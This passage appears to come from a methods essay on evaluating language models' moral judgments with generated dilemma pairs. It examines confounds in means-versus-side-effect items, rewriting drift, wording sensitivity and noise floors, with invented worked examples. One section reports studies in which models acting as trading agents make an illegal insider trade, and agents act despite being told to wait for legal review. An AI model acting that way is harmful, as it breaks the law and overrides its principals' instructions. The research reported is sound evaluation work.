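### Matching the severity of harm

An earlier version of the dataset had a more serious confound. *Off The Rails*, a 2023 workshop paper by Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, also described 50 scenarios and 400 items, but GPT-4 wrote the means and side-effect situations in a single answer. The prompt required the side-effect situation to be independent of the means situation, so the two versions could be entirely different stories about the same agent.

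Two of the researchers read all 50 scenarios and judged that about 90% followed the intended structure. They knew what the study was testing, unlike the blind coders recommended for Rosa's story. Five members of the laboratory then rated the harm and the good in ten scenarios on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Side effect | Means |
|---|---|---|
| How harmful the harm is | 2.80 | 4.10 |
| How good the good outcome is | 3.10 | 4.40 |

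The means versions involved worse harms and greater benefits. The researchers say that harm varied more than good between the two structures, but their averages differ by 1.30 points for both harm and good.

In this version, people rated side-effect cases 0.09 points more permissible than means cases, but the interval (−0.02 to 0.19) includes zero. They rated the harm 0.33 points more intended when it was a means. The severity of the harm, with a coefficient of −0.57, predicted permissibility much better than causal structure did.

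The researchers ran a second analysis meant to adjust for severity, but the gap in permissibility fell surprisingly little, from 0.09 to 0.04. If a coefficient of −0.57 applies to each point of harm, the extra 1.30 points in the means cases should have lowered their ratings by 0.57 × 1.30 = 0.74, far more than the whole gap. Even if the researchers standardised the harm ratings first, the expected reduction would be about 0.6.

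A likely explanation is that the correction used a single harm rating for each scenario, as the description of the analysis suggests. Both versions of a scenario would then have the same rating, so the correction could not remove a difference between them. Fränken and colleagues acknowledged that uncontrolled severity might explain why their permissibility results did not match earlier research.

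For the 2024 version, they controlled severity through the prompt, which gave GPT-4 examples of mild and severe harm and asked it to pair a mild harm with a mild good, and a severe harm with a very good outcome. Then 80 people who did not judge the acts rated how good or bad each event was on a seven-point scale. The researchers reversed the scale for half of the design, in case people favoured one end.

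Ratings differed by 1.42 points between severe and mild harms and by 0.69 between very good and mildly good outcomes, with no credible difference between means and side-effect cases. The main experiment then used only items with a mild harm and a mild good, because severe harm had previously overshadowed the other factors.

This removed the difference in average severity, though individual pairs among the ten scenarios could still be mismatched. The estimated effect on permissibility was 0.09 in both versions, but the interval became narrower and no longer included zero. The effect on intention ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.19, possibly because the worse harms in the older means cases had made people more inclined to call them intended, as Knobe's findings would suggest.

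The mild harms limit how far the results apply to trolley cases. People may have little objection to using a temporary park closure as a means to an end but still object strongly to using a death that way.

### Force, contact and event order

None of the slots specifies force, contact or the order of events, so these depend on the story the model writes. The table compares Noor's item with the four example items in the workshop paper. The last column shows whether the people who bear the harm also benefit, since Christensen and colleagues found that it matters who benefits.

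| Item and label | What is harmed | Does the good depend on the harm? | Personal force or contact by the agent | Event order | Do the victims benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor renovates a park (means) | Residents' use of the park | On the closure, not on anyone's loss | None | Harm, then good | Yes |
| Jake orders the demolition of a historical building to make room for a hospital (means) | The building | No, the building is in the way | None | Harm, then good | The victim is a building |
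| Sarah orders the killing of a child to get approval for a military mission (means) | The child | Yes, on the killing | None | Harm, then good | No |
| Quentin does not stop a school programme that requires longer hours (side effect) | Children, who become more tired | No | None | Together | Yes |
| Elena builds observation towers that damage a habitat (side effect) | The habitat | No | None | Probably harm first | The victim is a habitat |

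Personal force and contact are absent from all five items, but the template did not exclude them. The agents are an architect, an urban planner, a military strategist, a teacher and a conservationist, who act by giving orders or running projects. The workshop prompt specified only the first letters of the agent's name and profession. A story about a surgeon or a lifeguard could easily involve a push, possibly in only one of the two structures, because the model wrote them separately.

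Event order changes between items, and the instructions in the workshop paper probably made this worse. GPT-4's prompt for means cases stated in capital letters that the harm must come first. For side-effect cases, one slot described the harm as a side effect "of Good", while another described it as a side effect of the action, which is a different causal graph. If the good outcome causes the harm, the harm has to come last, so the prompt encouraged opposite orders for the two structures. The same confound exists between the switch and footbridge cases.

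The 2024 paper also describes the harm in side-effect cases as a side effect of the good outcome, although its simplified prompt contains no instruction about order. In a fork, the harm can come before the good outcome, so one more instruction could have kept the order the same in both structures.

The labels also fit some items better than others. Jake's building is an obstacle, like the man on the narrow footbridge whom Joe pushes aside to reach the switch. If the building vanished, Jake could put up the hospital more easily. Sarah's case is the only one of the three means items in which the good clearly depends on the harm, because the mission cannot start without an approval that the killing secures. Quentin's item is supposed to be an omission, but Quentin introduced the programme himself, so he acts first and then fails to stop himself.

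Sarah's and Elena's stories differ in intention, but also in whether a child dies, whether there is a human victim, and probably how believable they are, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of intention. Using the mild harms of the 2024 version would rule out Sarah's story, but Jake's building would still not be a means to an end.

### What the graph fixes and what the prose decides

A causal graph determines what would happen if one event were missing. The answer is the same for every story that matches the graph, so an author doesn't have to work it out again for each setting.

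The other features of a story don't depend on which arrows the graph contains. Personal force, contact and distance describe how the action causes the harm, and severity describes the harm itself.

| Feature | Does the graph fix it? |
|---|---|
| Whether the good depends on the harm | Yes, if the sentences match the graph |
| Whether the harm would happen anyway | Yes, if the story names the outside cause |
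| Event order | Only that causes come before their effects |
| Personal force, contact, distance | No |
| Severity of the harm, size of the benefit | No |
| Who the victim is, and whether the victim benefits | No |
| How believable each causal step is | No |
| The agent's plan | Only if the agent understands the situation |
| Wording | No, though set sentence patterns help |

Wording alone can reverse a model's verdict on the same causal graph. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on four wordings of the footbridge push, 100 times each. The causal structure, force and contact were the same in all four. GPT-4o rejected the push in at least 97% of runs with every wording. The smaller GPT-4o-mini rejected it in 93%, 100% and 100% of runs with three of the wordings, but in only 8% with the other. That gap of at least 85 points is much larger than any effect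 of intention in OffTheRails.

Details about the people involved can also change a model's judgment. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) had GPT-4o add context to existing dilemmas, for example by turning a stranger into a family member or describing the victims' suffering vividly. They told it to keep the available actions, the number of people and the main outcomes fixed. Most of the 22 models they tested then became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the act that breaks a moral rule. A generator that made the victim a relative in one version and a stranger in the other could therefore produce a gap in judgments without any change in intention.

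Their procedure relies on a list of things to keep fixed and a manual review, not on a causal graph. After the review, 302 of the 680 original dilemmas remained in the dataset. The list doesn't mention force, contact or event order. To test intention, it would also need a rule about purpose clauses, because one type of added context spells out the benefit with phrases such as "to prevent greater loss of life", which tell the reader what the agent is aiming at.

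A flaw in a template is harder to spot than a flaw in one story, because it appears in every item and looks like part of the design. Later datasets can then inherit it. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of existing datasets, finds that new ones build on old ones in ways that reinforce and obscure the original shortcomings. Publishing the items that failed a check makes such flaws easier to find. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a benchmark built with help from language models to test for a bias towards omissions, reports its filtering steps in an appendix.

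### A template with less for the model to decide

An author can fix more of the story in advance and leave the model only the details that both versions share. The following template is a new example based on the plank story:

> {Danger} is heading towards {five people}. {Agent} can slide {object} forward by {movement}. {Object} will knock {victim} into {channel} and fall in behind {victim}. Both will reach {gap}, where {victim} will die on impact. Of the two, only {blocker} is wide enough to close {gap} and save {five people}.

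The model fills every slot except {movement} and {blocker}. A program then writes four versions by setting {blocker} to the victim or the object, and {movement} to a push with both hands or a button that starts a motor. GPT-4's trouble with means and side effects doesn't affect the pairs, because the model never has to choose between them. The frame fixes the contact, the event order and the number of people, and both versions in a pair have the same victim and the same death.

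The model could still choose an object that makes a far better barrier than a human body. The author would need to check each story for disbelief, as with Rosa's, and could drop those that fail. Some dangers can't be used at all, since few things that threaten five people will stop when a body blocks a gap.

This template would produce less varied stories than the one in OffTheRails, which covers parks, schools and military missions because it specifies so little about what happens. This template's stories would all be about people and objects blocking gaps. If the idea of a human barrier is odd, all of them would share the oddity. An author could write several templates, such as one in which a sensor responds either to the victim's heart or to the gas, as in the story of Lena and Omar, and generate a few stories from each. Comparing the gap in judgments across templates would show whether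 the result depends on the kind of mechanism, which stories from a single template can't show, however many there are.

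## When does automated rewriting break the control?

A fixed template suits stories written from scratch, but many tests of language models start from existing dilemmas. One model rewrites each dilemma, and other models judge the result. Each rewrite is a perturbation, a deliberate edit made to see whether the verdict changes.

Testers make such edits for two reasons. A nuisance edit changes something that should not matter, such as a name or the weather, and a consistent judge should give the same verdict afterwards. A targeted edit changes one feature that might matter, such as whether a death is a means. Both kinds can change more than the tester intended, as these invented cases show:

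| Edit | Kind | What may change by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Rename Joe as Yusuf | Nuisance | Joe's apparent religion or nationality |
| Change sunshine to rain | Nuisance | The rails are wet, so the rescue seems less certain |
| Paraphrase the story | Nuisance | A harsher verb, a missing reason, a different order |
| Replace the push by hand with a pole | Targeted | The pole looks like a weapon |
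| Make the death a means | Targeted | Force, contact, event order, length |

If a paraphrase accidentally makes a foreseen death look planned, a judge that notices the difference will seem inconsistent. If an edit meant only to change a death from a side effect to a means also adds a push, the tester will wrongly attribute the effect of personal force to intention.

### What one instruction can change

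Suppose a tester gives a language model this side-effect story, which is 44 words long:

> A loaded cart is rolling down a mine tunnel towards five miners. Nadia can pull a lever that sends it into a side passage. The five will be safe. The cart will then hit and kill a miner who is working in the passage.

The instruction is "Rewrite this so that the miner's death is an intended means of saving the five." The rewrite below is invented, but a model could easily produce something like it. The new wording is in bold.

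> A loaded cart is rolling down a mine tunnel towards five **terrified** miners. Nadia **knows that only a heavy body can stop it. She grabs** a miner who is working **beside her and shoves him into its path.** The cart **hits and kills him, and his body brings it to a halt.** The five **are** safe.

| Feature | Original | Rewrite | Did the tester ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the miner's body | None | Stops the cart | Yes |
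| Personal force | No | Yes | No |
| Contact | No | Yes | No |
| Distance | Far | Within arm's reach | No |
| Existing threat redirected | Yes | No | No |
| What Nadia acts on | The cart | The miner | No |
| Event order | Act, rescue, harm | Act, harm, rescue | No |
| Status of the act | Something Nadia can do | Something she does | No |
| Emotive words | None | "Terrified", "grabs", "shoves" | No |
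| Length | 44 words | 56 words | No |

The rewrite has turned a switch case into a footbridge case. A model might well do this because the best-known story about killing someone as a means involves a push.

Better instructions could prevent most of these changes, but not the change in event order. In the original, the five are safe before the miner dies, but in a means case the harm has to come first because it is what saves them. To keep the order fixed, the tester has to start from a story in which the harm already comes first, such as the weight version of the loop pair.

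### Forbidding changes and checking for them

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how easily the moral verdicts of language models change. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 edited versions of each post, and four other models judged who was at fault.

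| Group of edits | What Gemini had to do | What the prompts told it to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Surface (3) | Remove a sentence, change a trivial detail or add an irrelevant sentence | Outcomes in all three, intentions in two |
| Point of view (2) | Retell the post in the first person without forum slang, or in the third person | Activities, settings and relationships |
| Persuasion (6) | Add a line that makes the narrator or the other person look worse or better | Events and outcomes |

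To check whether Gemini complied, two raters read 100 of the roughly 32,000 rewrites and answered five yes-or-no questions about each. Both found that all 100 kept the core conflict. One noticed unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in 8.

The two raters agreed on whether Gemini had changed too much in 75 of the 100 rewrites. One rater marked 19 rewrites as changed too much and the other marked 8, which makes 26 different rewrites, with only one marked by both. Marking that many at random would produce an overlap of one or two. So the raters were not picking out the same changes, and none of these counts is a reliable estimate of how often Gemini changed too much.

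Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that 94% of the rewrites passed all checks, so the raters must have passed some that contained unintended changes. They describe the problems behind the disagreements as minor, such as shifts in tone or details out of context. A shift in tone may be minor in a test of general consistency, but it could spoil a test of intention. The raters also weren't asked separately about intentions, so the audit doesn't show how often Gemini broke the rule about them.

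The examples in the paper's appendix show how an edit can go beyond its instructions. Each one changed the verdict of at least three of the four models, so they are not typical.

- Gemini had to remove a non-essential sentence from a post about body image. It removed the one that gave the narrator's age, height and weight.
- Gemini had to change one trivial detail in a conversation about an inheritance. It added a detail instead, that the people were having breakfast.
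- In a post about a gaming chair, the narrator needed a chair, and the ex said to keep it after they broke up. The third-person version, at least as printed, leaves out both the need and the timing.

The last example loses a reason and part of the order of events, both of which a controlled pair has to hold fixed. The prompts for the point-of-view edits did not mention intentions, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even rewrites meant to preserve content can subtly change how prominent an intention is.

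### When the label does not match the story

Unlike the edits to the Reddit posts, the benchmark in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) was designed to vary whether harm is a means or a side effect. It tests models that accept images as well as text, using 23 dilemmas, each in eight versions that vary personal force, intention, and whether the agent benefits. A program fills in a template for each version, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then rewrites the text to make it more fluent.

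The paper's definition of personal force conflates force with contact. The appendix describes it as "direct, unmediated physical contact" and cites Greene and colleagues, who had used a push with a pole to separate the two. The next sentence is closer to the original definition because it requires the agent to generate the force that strikes the victim. The main text uses a third version, direct harm as opposed to harm through an intermediary.

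The published items seem to follow the broadest of these definitions:

| What the agent does | Label for personal force | Label for intention |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls two weak passengers out of a sinking lifeboat | Yes | Means |
| Phones the parents of a friend who is self-harming, which breaks a promise | Yes | Side effect |
| Swears an oath that conflicts with the agent's beliefs | Yes | Means |
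| Tells a colleague to share out a bonus unequally | No | Means |
| Turns off a patient's call alert, so that the patient dies and cannot infect others | No | Means |

Phoning someone and swearing an oath involve neither force nor contact. These items seem to count as personal in the broad sense that Christensen and colleagues used, because the agent acts without going through anyone else.

The intention labels are also doubtful. The lifeboat passengers are a weight to shed, like the man in the speedboat story, and the others would be safe if those passengers vanished. The lifeboat item switches from "pull" to "throw" for the same act, and both are borderline cases of personal force.

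Changing a feature can apparently change the whole story. The printed example of the dilemma named "footbridge" is a switch case with no bridge, in which a driver whose brakes have failed can steer away from six people and kill three others. If other versions of this dilemma do involve a push from a bridge, comparing them with the driver version would bring back most of the confounds in the classic switch and footbridge pair.

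The rewriting step could also change force, intention or event order. Yang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to keep the characters' traits and the final yes-or-no question, but did not tell it to preserve these three features. They checked the pictures by having a model describe them and comparing the words in its descriptions with five broad moral themes, such as care and loyalty. They do not report having human readers check the force and intention labels.

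These results are the closest this group of studies comes to a test of means against side effects. With text alone, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-90B was less willing to act when the harm was a means, with a log odds ratio of −0.42. That would correspond to a drop from 50% acceptance in side-effect cases to about 40% in means cases. When the same dilemmas were shown as images, the log odds ratio was +0.06, so the reluctance disappeared. For GPT-4o-mini, the effect was not significant with text and was +0.15 with images.

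Yang and colleagues conclude that images weaken the models' objection to using people. Their statistical model adjusts for the force label, but this adjustment can't hold force fixed if the label covers phone calls and oaths. The nearly 72,000 items behind these estimates come from only 23 dilemmas. Each item has its own wording, which averages out some accidents of phrasing but not a consistent difference between the means and side-effect templates.

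All six models in the study date from before 2026. None of the four 2026 studies in this section tests current models on harm as a means versus harm as a side effect while holding personal force, as Greene and colleagues defined it, constant.

### A single word can act as the cue

Even when an edit leaves force and event order unchanged, a judge may respond to the word that signals the feature. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found an example of this inside the models. They searched 14 models whose internals can be inspected for the parts that change how a model completes a phrase such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally".

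A part that changes this answer could be responding to the moral subject, to any request for a judgment, or just to the word "morally". To tell these apart, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a moral standard, in another standard (such as manners or good evidence), or only in how good a thing or situation is. They showed each pair with and without the word "morally".

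Part of the analysis concerned features, which are recurring patterns in a model's activity that a separately trained tool extracts. Most of the features that had seemed moral responded mainly to the word. In 12 of the 14 sets, more features distinguished moral pairs from other pairs about norms than distinguished one kind of norm from another. Without the word, this was true of only three sets.

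The same problem exists for intention. A rewriting model may mark a means with "in order to" or "deliberately" and a side effect with "unfortunately". A change in verdict could then be a response to the wording, as with Noor's park. A tester can use the same remedy and run every pair twice, once with the purpose stated and once with only the facts that imply it. An effect that appears only when the purpose is stated is weak evidence that the tested model follows the causal structure. It could also mean that the tested model needs the explicit wording to notice the structure, so a manipulation check is still necessary.

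Liga and colleagues controlled their pairs more strictly than the other three studies. Both versions of a pair had the same number of tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), and moral and non-moral pairs had edits of the same size in the same position. Five annotators who didn't know the purpose of the study then rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept 227 under a rule they had set beforehand. This was feasible partly because each item was a short phrase rather than a 150-word story.

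Matching the length was a precaution. The errors that Liga and colleagues list among their results have other causes, and two of these apply to dilemma pairs:

- They found that comparing moral prompts with controls that had a different surrounding text exaggerated how specifically moral a component was, because the difference between the texts counted as moral content. This is another reason to keep the setting and the final question the same throughout an intention pair.
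- Components also looked more specific when the researchers tested them on the pairs they had used to select them. A tester who generates 100 rewrites, keeps the 20 with the widest gaps and reports the average gap of those 20 makes the same mistake.

### How far irrelevant edits move verdicts

A language model's verdict may change when a tester repeats the same question, because its output is partly random. The verdict may also change after an edit that should not matter. The rate of such changes is a noise floor, and an effect of intention is credible only if it exceeds that floor.

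Van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimated the first kind of floor by asking each model about every unedited post three times. They counted a flip whenever the verdict on an edited post differed from the majority of those three verdicts. They concluded that flip rates for the surface edits, which averaged 7.5%, were largely within the noise floor of 4% to 13%.

The floor and the flip rate aren't directly comparable. The floor is the share of posts on which three runs did not all agree, so the model has three chances to produce an odd verdict, while the flip rate gives it only one. If a model gives its less common verdict in 10% of runs, three runs will disagree 27% of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.9), but a fourth run will differ from the majority of those three only about 12% of the time.

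When a model wavers between two verdicts, the three-run figure is between 1.5 and 3 times the chance that a single new run will flip. Dividing the published floors by these numbers gives a fairer range, in the last column:

| Model | Point-of-view edits | Surface edits | Three runs not unanimous | Estimated flips with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.9% | 1.3% to 2.6% |
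| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.8% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.1% to 4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.0% | 8.2% | 13.4% | 4.5% to 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.2% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 3.3% to 6.5% |
| All four | 24.3% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 2.8% to 5.5% |

By this estimate, the surface edits changed the verdicts of three of the four models a few points more often than repeating the same question would have. DeepSeek's flips could all be noise. Either the models respond to trivial details, or some of the edits were not trivial, such as the one that removed the narrator's weight.

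The point-of-view edits clearly exceed the floor for every model, but the forum, first-person and third-person versions also came with different instructions and answer labels. In a separate test on 100 unedited posts, moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. Different labels could therefore account for some of the 24.3%. An author who compares two versions of a dilemma should keep the rest of the prompt fixed as well as the story.

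The floor also depends on the story. Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody changed much more often than verdicts that blamed only the other person. A tester can't measure the floor on easy cases and apply it to hard ones, so the tester has to make the irrelevant edits to the same stories used for the intention pairs.

### Larger edits have a higher floor

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, compared different kinds of irrelevant edits. They used a published scenario in which a language model works as a trading agent and can make an illegal trade on inside information. They ran each version 300 times per model and counted how often the model made the trade.

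They used Cramér's V to measure how strongly the answers depended on the version. V is 0 if the version makes no difference and 1 if it determines the answer. With two versions, equal numbers of runs and an average rate of 50%, V is the gap between the two rates. A V of 0.13 would then mean rates of 43.5% and 56.5%, and a V of 0.53 would mean 23.5% and 76.5%.

| What the edit changed | Cramér's V, averaged over four models |
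|---|---|
| The stock's name, the tools' names, or the name of the AI or its manager | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| The company's name, or the formatting | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Wording and sentence structure, alone or with other changes | Above 0.53 |

Libert and colleagues suggest that effects tend to grow with the amount of text changed. Replacing the company's name, for example, changes more text than replacing the manager's name because the company's name also appears in e-mail addresses. Their evidence is a pattern across a few kinds of edit, not a controlled test of length. Rewording can also alter what a sentence implies, which replacing a manager's name seldom does. The averages hide large differences between models. Llama 3.3 never made the illegal trade with some company names but did so in up to 88.7% of runs with other variants.

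Three other models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, never made the trade in 27,000 runs of the edited versions. Their floor is zero, but a model that always gives the same answer would also show no effect of intention, so a useful test needs stories on which the model's verdict can change in either direction.

The main experiment in the same study included newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Libert and colleagues wrote three scenarios in which an AI agent has to act or wait, including one about a chemical leak where it has been told to wait for legal review. Each scenario had five paraphrases at each of five levels of stakes, with 100 runs of each text. At a single level of stakes, the rate at which a model acted differed between paraphrases by up to 99 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97 for GPT-5.4 and 46 for Mistral Large, the steadiest model.

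With 100 runs, chance could not produce gaps that wide. The paraphrases were supposed to preserve every morally relevant feature, but Libert and colleagues report no check of this. A paraphrase that softens "wait for legal review" into a preference changes the dilemma, and a model that then acts more often may be responding sensibly. Without blind readers to check the paraphrases, the 99-point gap could come from unstable models, uneven paraphrases or both.

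Setting the temperature (how much randomness a model uses in choosing words) to zero does not remove the noise floor either. In the trading scenario, Libert and colleagues found that rates varied by 3 to 10 points between repeated batches of 300 runs, whatever the temperature.

For intention pairs, these results mean that the irrelevant edits should be as large as the targeted one. If the means version differs from the side-effect version by one word, replacing a different single word gives a fair baseline. If a model has rewritten half the story, the baseline should also rewrite half the story but keep the victim's role unchanged.

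### Working out an effect above the floor

The numbers in this part are invented. Suppose a tester has 200 side-effect stories and a model gives one verdict on each. The tester asks again with the stories unchanged, then after an irrelevant rewording, then after an edit of the same size as the rewording that makes the harm a means instead of a side effect.

| Edit | Accept to reject | Reject to accept | All flips | Net shift towards rejection |
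|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 (4%) | 0 |
| Irrelevant rewording | 16 | 14 | 30 (15%) | 2 (1%) |
| Harm becomes a means | 34 | 8 | 42 (21%) | 26 (13%) |

In the last row, 21% of verdicts changed, 17 points more than when the same question was asked again. But an irrelevant rewording alone changed 15%. The 6-point difference between the last row and the rewording has a 95% interval of about −2 to 14, so it could be chance. A tester who looked only at the last row might wrongly report that intention changed 21% of verdicts.

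Counting every flip ignores direction, which matters because people who care about intention should move towards rejection, while noise should push verdicts both ways. The net shift is 13 points after the intention edit and 1 point after the rewording, a difference of 12 points with an interval of about 4 to 20. Both intervals treat the two edits as independent, which probably makes them wider than necessary because both edits are compared with the same first verdicts.

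Repeated runs allow a finer test of a single story. Suppose the tester writes five wordings of one story and then changes one word in each to make the harm a means. The model judges each of the ten texts 100 times, and the table gives its approval rates:

| Wording | Side effect | Means | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| B | 55% | 47% | 8 points |
| C | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
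| D | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| E | 65% | 54% | 11 points |
| Average | 62% | 50% | 12 points |

Libert and colleagues separate the effect of wording from chance by subtracting the variance that random sampling would produce. Applied to the side-effect column, the calculation is:

- Variance between the five wordings: 232.5
- Variance expected from 100 runs each: 62 × 38 / 100 = 23.6
- Variance due to wording: 232.5 − 23.6 = 208.9, a standard deviation of about 14 points

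Wording alone therefore changes approval by more than intention does on average. If a rewriting model had produced the means version separately, the tester might have compared wording A of the side-effect story with wording D of the means story and found a gap of 45 points. Comparing wording D of the side-effect story with wording A of the means story would have given a gap of −22 points, making it seem more acceptable to harm people as a means than as a side effect.

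Changing one word within each wording avoids this problem, because any effect of wording A is the same in both versions. The five gaps have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so the average gap of 12 has a 95% interval of about 5 to 19. If the tester had ten unrelated wordings, five for each version, with the same approval rates, the interval would run from about −7 to 31. It is therefore better to have the model paraphrase the story first, and then to make the targeted edit by hand or with a program.

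A noise floor accounts only for accidental changes that vary from one rewrite to the next. If the rewriting model adds a push every time it makes a harm intended, approval may fall by 40 points, far above any noise floor, and the push could explain the whole drop. Testing for that requires a rewrite that adds the push without making the harm a means. In the mine story, Nadia could shove the miner into the side passage on her way to the lever, and the cart could then kill him after the five were safe. If approval fell as far for that version as for the means version, the result would give no reason to think that the tested model objected to using the miner's body.
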